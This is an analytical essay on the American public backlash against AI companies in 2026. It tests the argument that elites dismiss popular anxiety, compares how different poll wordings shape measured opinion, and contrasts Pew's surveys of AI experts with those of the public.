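# The Public Backlash Against AI Developers and the Claim That Elites Ignore Popular Anxiety

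## The backlash and the argument about it

Since late 2022 many Americans have turned against artificial intelligence and the companies that build it. The backlash includes gloomy answers to pollsters, campaigns against data centres (the warehouses of servers that AI models run on), jeers at graduation speeches, votes, and a few violent attacks. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five national surveys, each based on a random sample of adults, and found more negative views than positive ones in all five.

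A now common explanation among journalists and politicians is that people are angry in large part because leaders in technology and politics dismiss their fears about AI. Some also hope that policy will change once enough people see how little their leaders care. This argument, referred to here as the indifference argument, is easier to repeat than to test, partly because it combines three claims of different kinds, and partly because its main term, "elites", covers people who publicly oppose one another.

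### The groups

AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and their leaders. AI insiders are the wider group of people who research, build, fund or sell AI for a living, wherever they live. The term includes a machine-learning professor in Ohio but not a nurse in San Francisco, even though she lives in a technical hub, a place where AI firms and their staff cluster. The public is the whole adult population.

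People confuse these groups without noticing. The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 US adults and 1,000 AI experts. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Pew's Eileen Yam, said the public holds many beliefs that hardly exist "in Silicon Valley". But Pew compared the public with AI experts, and most people in the San Francisco Bay Area are not AI experts.

"Elites" here means AI company leaders, major investors, senior officials and recognised experts. They disagree about a great deal. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would shield it when its models cause large-scale harm, and Anthropic opposed it, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", in a post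 quoted at length in Solnit's *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (2026).

Officials are divided too. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress on data centres from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster); Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) reported that Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked "the titans of Silicon Valley" in a victory speech. In California, though, Governor Gavin Newsom opposed a proposed tax on billionaires, as did the state's technology leaders. So no one can check the claim that elites ignore the public without knowing which elites it refers to.

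### From ChatGPT to the midterms

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought AI to a mass audience, in November 2022. Creative workers were among the first to push back. According to WIRED, as quoted in Slashdot's *Has an AI Backlash Begun?*, their resistance grew with the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike and then with a wave of copyright lawsuits. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos, Sundar Pichai and Elon Musk stood among the guests at Donald Trump's inauguration, a scene that illustrates Talking Points Memo's *AI, 'Populism' and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La*. TIME took state elections later that year in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia as early signs of AI's importance in politics.

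In the first quarter of 2026 developers cancelled a record number of data-centre projects, according to figures in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*. In April attackers struck the homes of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre. That spring graduating students booed speakers who praised AI. On July 14 New York became the first state to enforce a moratorium on building data centres, according to a WIRED post in Drudge Retort's *How Public Opinion Is Turning Against AI* (2026). In September Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, headlined the same Washington conference against AI, which is the focus of The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism* (2026). In the midterm elections of November 3, voters passed about two dozen measures against data centres. They also elected new governors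 in Texas, Ohio and Georgia who had taken a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

### Populism, salience and external efficacy

The political scientist Cas Mudde defines populism as the view that society divides into a pure people and a corrupt elite, and that politics should express the people's general will. A resident who opposes a data centre because they believe the company and the county board colluded at the town's expense is thinking like a populist, while a neighbour who opposes it because they expect a higher electricity bill is not.

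Mudde calls populism a "thin-centred" ideology because it includes few ideas about the kind of society its holders want. They usually take those ideas from another ideology, such as socialism or nativism. This is how Sanders and Bannon could both denounce the corporate oligarchs behind AI from the same stage while wanting very different countries. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers AI, uses the term "AI populism" for the view that AI is itself an elite political project for people to resist.

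Mudde argues that populists use "elite" as a moral label for people with the wrong values. For populists, money or power alone does not make someone elite, which is why very rich men can lead populist parties. But if "elite" just means "whoever has contempt for the people", then elites dismiss popular anxiety by definition, and a senator who takes the anxiety seriously no longer counts as elite. Evidence can count against the claim only if we first identify the elites by the positions they hold.

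Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, whichever side they take. A voter can sincerely tell a pollster that AI will do harm and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices. Sun (2026), in *AI populism's warning shots*, wrote in April that AI was rising in salience faster than any other issue among American voters. But an issue can rise quickly from a low starting point and still matter much less to voters than the cost of living.

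Survey researchers use "external efficacy" to mean the belief that government responds to people like oneself. They usually measure it with a method that dates to 1952, when Angus Campbell's group at the University of Michigan began asking Americans whether they agreed with statements such as "I don't think public officials care much what people like me think". Someone who agrees has low external efficacy. Arzheimer (2008), in *Political Efficacy*, separates this from internal efficacy, which is people's confidence in their own political abilities. A retired lawyer may understand everything said at a zoning hearing and still think that the board had already made its decision. *Artificial Debates* describes Americans who want their government to regulate AI but do not believe that it will, which is an example of low external efficacy.

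Low external efficacy is common. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, reported that across 26 countries an average of 40% of people think their political system gives people like them a say. A feeling that common can't by itself explain why anger at AI rose when it did. The Michigan statement is also about public officials, and Sam Altman is not an elected official. The indifference argument depends on a broader belief that those in charge, in companies as well as in government, do not care what people like oneself think. Perceived elite indifference is a reasonable name for this belief, which people can hold whether or not it is true.

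### Three claims in one argument

The indifference argument comes apart into these claims:

1. Elites dismiss popular anxiety about AI. This is a description.
2. The dismissal drives the backlash. This is a claim about cause.
3. Exposing the dismissal can change policy. This is a political forecast.

Writers often treat the claim that the AI industry communicates badly and the claim that this caused the backlash as one claim. The New Republic, for example, mentions the industry's "tone-deaf public messaging" and its part in the public's hostility in a single sentence. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* gives a stronger version of the argument, in which English-speaking elites have looked after themselves since about 1980 and ordinary people therefore do not believe any promise to share the gains from AI. That may be right, but it is a different explanation, because it attributes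 the hostility to four decades of economic history that AI executives could not have changed by being more tactful.

Even if executives do brush people's fears aside, the backlash may have another cause, which is that people expect to lose by AI. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, says roughly this in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026). He says many Americans, judging by the last twenty years of technology, are not convinced that they will be among the winners. If Persily is right, executives' dismissiveness is not causing the backlash, and an attentive industry would meet much the same resistance.

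AI leaders may privately share the public's anxiety. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and "express fear privately". People who never hear those conversations could feel ignored and angry, even if they were wrong about what the leaders felt. Perceived indifference could therefore drive the backlash, and real indifference matters only as far as people can see it or feel its effects.

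The forecast can come true even if the other two claims are false. Sanders released a video, which Sun describes as viral, made largely of clips of AI executives speaking. The video could help to pass a law even if the executives had since changed their minds and most viewers had started out angry about their electricity bills. The forecast can also fail when both of the other claims are true. Leaders could be dismissive and the public furious about it, but voters could still care more about rent, or the industry could outspend its opponents. The California billionaire tax was heading for defeat against a well-funded campaign on the same night that voters elsewhere were restricting data centres.

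The description and the forecast are in tension. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* reprints a passage in which Michelle Goldberg of the New York Times suggests that technology billionaires might be slower to announce mass unemployment if public sentiment constrained them. She takes their openness as a sign that America's "democratic feedback loop" is broken. This is a good argument that the leaders are indifferent, but it also suggests that shaming them will be hard, since leaders who can ignore the public without consequence can probably do so openly.

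### What would count as evidence

To test the description, we have to look at what particular elites say and do, and distinguish between ignorance, contempt and inaction. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) infers a lack of concern from the labs' message that people must get on the train or be left behind, which is suggestive but weak evidence. Axios also reported that executives at several leading labs were surprised to learn how negative opinion was. Rahul Vohra, who runs an AI email company, answered a question about the poor polling with "We don't really see that," which sounds more like ignorance than indifference. Sun met something closer to real dismissal in early 2025, when she told AI safety advocates that she was interested in AI's effects on work and one replied, "I don't worry much about short-term harms." Those advocates include some of Altman's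 harshest critics, and people who accuse elites of indifference rarely have them in mind.

Concessions that required AI companies to give something up would count against the claim that elites ignore popular anxiety. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to subsidise utility rates near its data centres, and in April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund to spread the gains from AI. The New Republic discounts both because Microsoft's plan has no independent check and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has put millions into a political committee that fights state regulation of AI. Whether the companies follow through will be better evidence than the announcements.

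The causal claim is harder to test, because people who feel ignored might also oppose AI for other reasons. Someone who already dislikes AI will readily conclude that its makers don't care, and a general distrust of large institutions could produce both attitudes. Surveys that follow the same people over time would help, since they can show which attitude came first. A better test would be an experiment that randomly assigns people to read about either a dismissive executive or an attentive one, then asks both groups how much they want to restrict AI. It would count against the claim if opposition were just as high among people who feel heard, or if it followed only job losses and electricity prices. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman also asks whether the public always reacts to innovation this way. If it does, the conduct of today's executives explains little of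 the backlash.

How AI companies should respond depends on what is causing the backlash. Paul Argenti, who studies corporate reputation at Dartmouth College, told Axios that the first company to understand the power of communication "is going to win". Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said in CNBC's *Tech backlash reaches fever pitch* that treating the backlash as a public-relations problem would be "tremendously misguided". Argenti's advice makes sense if tone is a large part of the problem. It makes much less sense if people object to the future these companies are offering, or feel ignored because they have no say in it.

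To support the forecast, we would need a policy change and some reason to attribute it to the exposure of elites. If a county passes a moratorium to protect its water supply, opponents of data centres have won, but the moratorium isn't evidence about whether accusing elites of indifference works. It would be more useful to compare similar candidates or towns where some campaigns attacked the contempt of the powerful and others talked only about utility bills and water.

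Exposure might even backfire. Arzheimer reports that political efficacy, the belief that one has political influence, is a good predictor of voting and of joining protest marches, sit-ins and boycotts. If people become convinced that nobody at the top is listening, some may stay at home. I would expect the effect to vary, though, because that finding concerns efficacy as a whole, and people who trust their own abilities but distrust the system could well behave differently.

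Even a successful campaign may not deliver what anxious people asked for. Sun observes that "because AI" has become a justification for whatever policy someone already wanted, from single-payer health care for Sanders to government control over private AI companies for the Pentagon. The backlash will very likely change some policy, so a forecast that it will is a real test only if it specifies which policy will change and in which direction.

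## What Americans say about AI and how the question changes the answer

The claim that elites dismiss popular anxiety about AI can be true only if that anxiety exists, and how much of it pollsters find depends heavily on what they ask. The five surveys that Roser compared in November 2026 are a good place to start because all five pollsters published their full wording.

Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Gallup and Bentley University asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in "your day-to-day life" (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).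 The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people to predict AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years, from "very positive" to "very negative", with "equal" in the middle (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ipsos, polling for ABC News and the Washington Post, asked whether AI is good or bad for society (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

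| Survey | US adults and dates (2026) | What people judged | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 3,488, June 22–28 | Their feelings about AI's growing use in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | 3,270, May 4–11 | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University | 1,397, March 19–23 | Harm or good in their own day-to-day life | 55% | none offered | 34% |
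| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320, June 16–July 19 | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| ABC News | 2,545, October 9–13 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% | none offered | 42% |

More respondents gave the negative answer than the positive one in every row, but they were a majority in only three. Whether most Americans appear negative about AI therefore depends on the pollster.

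### How pollsters choose whom to ask

A probability sample is drawn at random from the population, which lets the pollster calculate how far chance alone is likely to have thrown off the result. Quinnipiac's interviewers call randomly generated phone numbers. The other four pollsters use standing panels whose members they recruited at random, mostly by post. Pew picks home addresses at random, so nearly every adult has a chance of selection (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

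Roser left out polls of opt-in panels, whose members sign up themselves, and gave an example to explain why. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly selected panel, 3% did.

All pollsters correct their samples by weighting. If adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of a sample, the pollster counts each of their answers double and everyone else's for slightly less than one. This works only for traits the pollster knows about. CBS News (2026) weighted a May poll by YouGov, whose panel members volunteer, to match the country on gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote. A sample can match on all five and still contain too many people who spend their days online. That matters in polls about AI because in the Annenberg survey, heavy users of AI split evenly between positive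 and negative (29% each), while people who had not used it in the past month were negative by 54% to 9%. A panel with too many AI users would make the country look more positive about AI than it is.

Opt-in polls on AI nevertheless point the same way as polls with random samples. In May, YouGov (2026) found 51% of Americans pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and 25% optimistic.

Weighting also reduces precision. Annenberg reports a design effect of 1.67, so its 1,320 interviews give about as much information as 790 from a simple random sample (1,320 divided by 1.67). The resulting margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way. That margin covers only random sampling error, and a change of wording can move a result much further.

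### What a middle answer does

Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited about AI, and 37% did. Ipsos offered no middle option. AI's admirers appear to make up a tenth of the country in Pew's figures and two-fifths in Ipsos's.

The negative side was 5 points larger in Ipsos's survey than in Pew's (57% against 52%), and the positive side was 33 points larger (42% against 9%). If the same people had answered both questions, and everyone who took a side for Pew had kept to it for Ipsos, nearly all of the undecided middle would have gone to "good". This is only an illustration, because no pollster put both questions to the same people and the surveys were more than three months apart. It also assumes that the questions measure the same thing, but Pew's measures the balance between concern and excitement, while Ipsos's asks for a verdict. Some of the 52% who told Pew they were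 more concerned may well be among the 42% who answered "good" for Ipsos, just as a patient about to have an operation is probably more concerned than excited but still thinks the operation is a good thing.

Gallup's and Quinnipiac's questions are more alike, since both asked people to compare harm with good. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, and 55% chose harm while 34% chose good. When Gallup included "equal amounts" as an option, 39% chose harm and 9% chose good. The share choosing harm was less than a third smaller in Gallup's poll, but the share choosing good was about three-quarters smaller. The comparison is imperfect because Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives and polled by phone, but it suggests that people hold favourable views of AI less firmly than hostile ones.

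Quinnipiac also asked about excitement and concern in separate questions. It found 80% of Americans at least somewhat concerned and 35% at least somewhat excited. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of people feel both. Pew asks these people to weigh one feeling against the other, and "equally" is probably the accurate answer for many of them.

Few Americans are strongly enthusiastic about AI, however the question is worded. In the Ipsos poll, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Quinnipiac found 38% very concerned and 6% very excited, and Annenberg found 21% expecting a very negative impact and 8% a very positive one. Most of the 42% who told Ipsos that AI is good for society seem to hold that view mildly, and so do most of those who called it bad, since fewer than a third of them chose "extremely bad".

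Some questions outside Roser's five surveys split people almost evenly. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) reports that 35% of the 1,000 people surveyed in May agreed that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, 37% disagreed and 27% did neither. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, which would have raised the share who agreed. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked registered voters in December 2025 about "programs like ChatGPT", and 41% called them good for America while 40% called them bad. Five months earlier, the same question had produced 48% good and 28% bad. The name of a familiar product may make people think of help with a letter, while "AI" may make them think of layoffs. The title of Roser's article, *No matter how you ask*, is therefore a little too strong, though it holds for the five surveys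 in it.

### How opinion has moved since 2021

Pew has asked its question six times. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
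| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Nearly all of the national rise came between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months after ChatGPT's release. A change in Pew's wording can't account for it. In 2021, Pew defined AI for respondents and referred to "computer programs". The 2022 survey used the new wording, but its result was almost identical to the 2021 one, and the jump came in the next survey.

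This timing is a problem for the indifference argument. If concern had already reached 52% by the summer of 2023, AI executives' statements in 2025 or 2026 cannot have raised it to that level. Those statements could still have made worried people angrier or more willing to act, which Pew's question does not measure.

Other pollsters did find that opinion worsened over the past year. In Gallup's polls, the share answering "more harm than good" rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, back to about its 2023 level of 40%. In Quinnipiac's, it rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share with no opinion fell by seven points over the same period, and the share expecting more good fell by four, so much of the change may have come from people making up their minds. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice in 2026, about four months apart, and found no clear change in how they expected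 AI to affect the country, but opposition to a data centre in their own area rose by about 12 points.

Concern about AI has stayed flat nationally in Pew's surveys since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. In 2023 the oldest group was 19 points more concerned than the youngest, and by 2026 the difference was 4. Excitement among the under-30s fell from 25% in 2021 to 11%. The group's membership has changed, since anyone aged 25 or over in 2021 has left it. But only about a sixth of the group turns over in two years, too few for newcomers to plausibly explain the rise in concern from 39% in 2024 to 55%, so many young adults must have changed their minds.

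Gallup found a similar turn, with the share of under-30s who say AI does more harm than good rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. In the Ipsos poll, 65% of under-30s called AI bad for society, against 53% of people aged 40 and over. In Quinnipiac's poll, Generation Z (born 1997 to 2008 in this poll) was no more pessimistic than the country as a whole about AI in day-to-day life, at 55%, but 81% expected fewer job opportunities, against 66% of baby boomers.

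Democrats have also grown more concerned about AI. The share who are more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, according to Anderson and Bishop, while the Republican share fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. By June 2026 Democrats stood at 56% and Republicans at 49%. Of the Democrats' 25-point rise, 15 points came by 2023, well before Donald Trump returned to office, so his closeness to the industry is unlikely to be the main cause. It fits the Republicans' decline better, though Pew's figures can't show why that happened.

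The size of the party gap also depends on the question. Annenberg found Democrats 5 points more negative than Republicans about AI's impact on the country, and Ipsos found them 16 points more likely to call AI bad for society. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

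### Good for me, bad for society

In the Ipsos poll, 50% of Americans said AI is good for them personally and 42% said it is good for society. At least 8% therefore said AI is good for them without saying it is good for society. *How do voters feel about AI* (Balara, 2025) reported a similar gap from a Fox News poll, in which 50% of voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life and 37% called it good for society. These answers can be consistent. A teacher may save an hour a night on lesson plans and still expect the same software to harm her pupils' writing.

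Some Americans think AI is good for them and object to it anyway. They seem to be judging what it does to other people. Nathaniel Persily's suggestion that many Americans doubt they will be among the winners cannot explain their objection.

Personal optimism does not hold up across polls, though. Quinnipiac found that a majority expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives. In February, more adults predicted a negative than a positive impact on themselves, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Both pollsters asked about the future, whereas Ipsos asked whether AI *is* good for people, so some respondents may like the AI they have now but distrust what comes next.

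The gap between what people fear for themselves and what they expect for others is wider when the question is about jobs. Quinnipiac found that 70% of Americans expect AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year before, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Annenberg asked a broader question in the spring, about losing a job or having hours cut, and about four in ten employed people were worried. That is a substantial share, but far smaller than the share who expect trouble for workers in general.

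### What people fear, and how likely they think it is

Ipsos asked people to rate several possible consequences of AI's growth. The shares who saw a "high risk" were:

- 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems
- 65% for the elimination of many jobs
- 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI
- 54% for greater economic inequality
- 33% for human extinction

People rated each item separately and didn't have to pick the worst, so the order reflects how many people see each risk as high. The order also depends on who wrote the list. When Annenberg asked about AI's expected impact on different areas of life, fewer people expected a negative impact on jobs (58%) than on personal privacy (69%) or children's safety online (61%).

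Polls consistently find that most Americans expect AI to reduce jobs, which is more notable than where job loss ranks in these lists. Pew found that 71% expected fewer jobs over twenty years, and Gallup found that 79% did over ten. In May, CBS News (2026) found that 65% expected a decrease and 18% an increase. Gallup's higher figure for a shorter period is odd, but part of the reason may be that Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, which 14% chose.

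In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI could threaten human survival, and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. A month later Ipsos found that 33% saw a high risk of extinction. These results are compatible, because concern reflects how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A homeowner may worry about fire and buy insurance without expecting the house to burn down. Roser concludes from the 73% that most Americans believe there is a risk, which is fair if "a risk" means any chance above zero, but the figure doesn't show that most Americans expect AI to kill them.

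Even the 33% is an imperfect measure of how likely people think extinction is. People call a nuclear plant "high risk" because an accident would be terrible, however rare, and some respondents may have used the phrase that way about AI. To measure perceived likelihood, a pollster would have to ask for a probability, or at least whether respondents think extinction is more likely than not.

People also have hopes for AI. Of the thirteen areas Annenberg asked about, medical research was the only one where more respondents expected AI to have a positive impact than a negative one, by 57% to 16%. People are warier of AI in patient care. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. When Quinnipiac asked people to imagine an AI tool proven to read medical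 scans more accurately than a human, 81% still wanted a human involved. To answer a general question about "AI", people have to average over all these uses, and different people may have different uses in mind.

### Slower or stopped

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said its pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought its pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure.

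About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast" in the AP-NORC poll. A few months earlier, YouGov (2026) had found the parties much closer, at 71% and 66%. Between the two polls, Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", and some Republicans may have followed him, but comparing two pollsters' samples can't establish that.

The answer "too fast" could come from someone who wants AI companies to spend an extra year on safety tests or from someone who wants the companies closed. In a September poll that separated the two views, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026). The AP-NORC poll gives some idea of what they want from a slower pace. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting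 workers. Only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation.

Support for a temporary pause is harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause in the most advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. More than a third of adults must have supported both, even though a company cannot pause development and continue it slowly at the same time. The pause proposal also included a reason that few people would reject. People may approve of each proposal when they hear it alone, so the two totals do not show which one they would choose.

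## How far the people who build AI differ from the public

In 2024 the Pew Research Center put many of the same questions to a random sample of American adults and to about 1,000 AI experts. The experts were far more hopeful about work, the economy and their own prospects, and the resulting report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is the usual evidence that people who work on AI think very differently from everyone else. But the two groups gave nearly the same answers on regulation and on whether AI companies deserve trust.

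### Whom Pew asked

Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from its standing panel between August 12 and 18, 2024. There is no list of AI experts, so researchers collected the names of everyone who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, then removed those who lived abroad. The conferences included NeurIPS (a large technical meeting), FAccT (on fairness and accountability), and trade events such as the AI Summit New York. Pew deliberately counted people who study AI's business uses, social effects and ethics as experts, along with people who build it.

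The list came to 8,377 people, and the researchers found email addresses for 7,933. Their first invitations in August brought very few replies, so they waited for the academic year to begin, rewrote the invitation and offered a $25 gift card. By October 31, 1,013 experts had completed the survey, a response rate of 12%.

The public's response rate was even lower, at 3%, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. But Pew can weight the public's answers to match census figures. No equivalent figures exist for AI experts, so Pew left their answers unweighted and warned that they represent only the experts who replied. Experts who are enthusiastic about AI may have been more willing to take part.

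That possibility casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on the direction of the gap. Among the experts who replied, 56% expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. The full list of experts would be no more positive than the public only if about 11% or fewer of those who never replied expected a positive impact.

The bigger problem is that two-thirds of these experts worked at colleges or universities and 21% at private companies, which could include a regional bank as well as Anthropic. Students made up 40% of the sample. Eligibility depended on having presented at a conference, so the survey could include a doctoral student who had presented a paper on biased hiring software but not an investor in OpenAI who had never spoken at one. The survey is therefore good evidence about AI researchers but much weaker evidence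 about the staff of the leading AI developers, especially their executives.

### Where the gap is wide, narrow or reversed

| Gap | Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% |
| Wide | AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| Wide | Positive impact on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Wide | Positive impact on the economy | 69% | 21% |
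| Wide | Positive impact on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| Wide | More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Wide | AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Narrow | Government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | about 60% |
| Narrow | Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| Narrow | I want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% |
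| Narrow | Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Reversed | Negative impact on elections | 61% | 50% |
| Reversed | Fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Reversed | Fewer jobs for lawyers | 38% | 23% |

The predictions in the table cover the next twenty years. The gap on jobs, 73% against 23%, comes from a question about AI's effect on "how people do their jobs", not on how many jobs there will be. A radiologist whose software catches more tumours is doing the job better, even if the hospital then hires fewer radiologists. When Pew asked about the number of jobs, 39% of experts expected fewer, 19% expected more and a third expected little difference.

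The experts were also calmer about job losses than their own forecasts might suggest. Only 25% were extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs, so at least 14% expected fewer jobs without being highly concerned about it. Among the public, 56% were highly concerned and 64% expected fewer jobs, so the equivalent minimum was 8%. An expert might be calm because new work has followed earlier inventions, or because the jobs at risk are other people's. Only the second reason looks much like indifference, and the survey can't separate the two.

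Some of the public's apparent pessimism is uncertainty. A third of adults were not sure whether AI would benefit or harm them, compared with 9% of experts. But the gap between the two groups hardly shrinks when unsure respondents are excluded. Among people who gave a definite answer, 84% of experts and 36% of the public expected to benefit.

Experts were more likely to expect AI to be good for themselves (76%) than for the country (56%). Part of that difference comes from the wording, because only the question about the country let people answer that AI's impact would be equally positive and negative.

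As a group, the experts in this sample were optimistic about AI in medicine and productivity, but only barely so about its effect on the country as a whole. Fewer than half (47%) said they were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life. One in five thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans within twenty years. That is lower than the public's 35%, but still a lot for people assessing their own field.

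### Shared distrust

Most experts and most of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Most in both groups also had little or no confidence that it would regulate AI effectively (53% of experts and 62% of the public), and they were about as doubtful of the companies. When Robert Wiblin pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people trust neither companies nor government to govern AI, Pew's Eileen Yam asked who was supposed to do it then.

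The experts' trust in companies differed by employer. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, almost the same as the public's 59%. Among those at private companies, the share was 39%.

On regulation, which legislators have to decide, most of the experts leaned the same way as most of the public. This complicates any account in which a unified expert class wants one thing and ordinary people want another. A senator who opposes new rules for AI cannot claim that the people who understand the technology generally share that position. The agreement may be shallow, though, because Pew did not ask what the rules should contain. One person may have been thinking of safety tests for the largest models and another of labels on fake photographs. Both surveys also came before the 2024 election.

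Experts were more pessimistic than the public on a few subjects. More of them expected harm to elections, and slightly more expected harm to the news (56% of experts against 51% of the public). The largest of these differences was over whether truck drivers would lose their jobs, probably because experts have more confidence in self-driving vehicles. 51% of experts said AI could already drive people around better than a professional driver, compared with 19% of the public.

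### How the AI Index uses the study

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of data from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, has brought these figures to a wider audience. According to its summary of the public opinion chapter, experts and the public "disagree on nearly everything about AI's future", except that both expect AI to hurt elections and personal relationships.

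That is too strong. It fits ten areas of life that Pew asked about, such as medical care and the economy, but leaves out the agreement on regulation and companies. The exceptions are also oddly chosen, because experts and the public were closer on the news (18% and 10% expected a positive impact) than on personal relationships (22% and 7%). The summary also describes the 50-point gap as a gap on "jobs", which could lead readers to think that experts expect plenty of them.

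The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap between AI insiders* described a growing gap, but a single survey of experts cannot show whether the gap is growing. The public's answers to Pew's question about excitement and concern have hardly changed, with 11% more excited than concerned in 2024 and 9% in 2026. If the gap on that question has widened much, experts must have become more excited since 2024, and Pew's figures do not show whether they have.

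The AI Index also includes newer forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a Forecasting Research Institute project that asks experts and members of the public to predict specific developments. Across 68 forecasts, the experts generally expected faster progress than the public did. Their median forecast was that generative AI would assist 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the public's was 10%. (The chapter's highlights give the experts' figure as 80%, which contradicts its text.) But people who expect fast progress don't necessarily welcome it, and an engineer who thinks AI will soon do most office work may be more frightened than a neighbour who thinks it is a fad.

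In a 2025 Elon University study, also in the Index, 48% of the public and 30% of experts expected AI to do more harm than good to people's decision-making by 2035. The experts were again more hopeful, but by a smaller margin than on the economy.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI industry and policy, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It asked for economic predictions and views on policy, so it does not update Pew's findings on excitement or personal benefit. Experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining, while the public supported both those and broader measures, including a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

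### Doubts inside the laboratories

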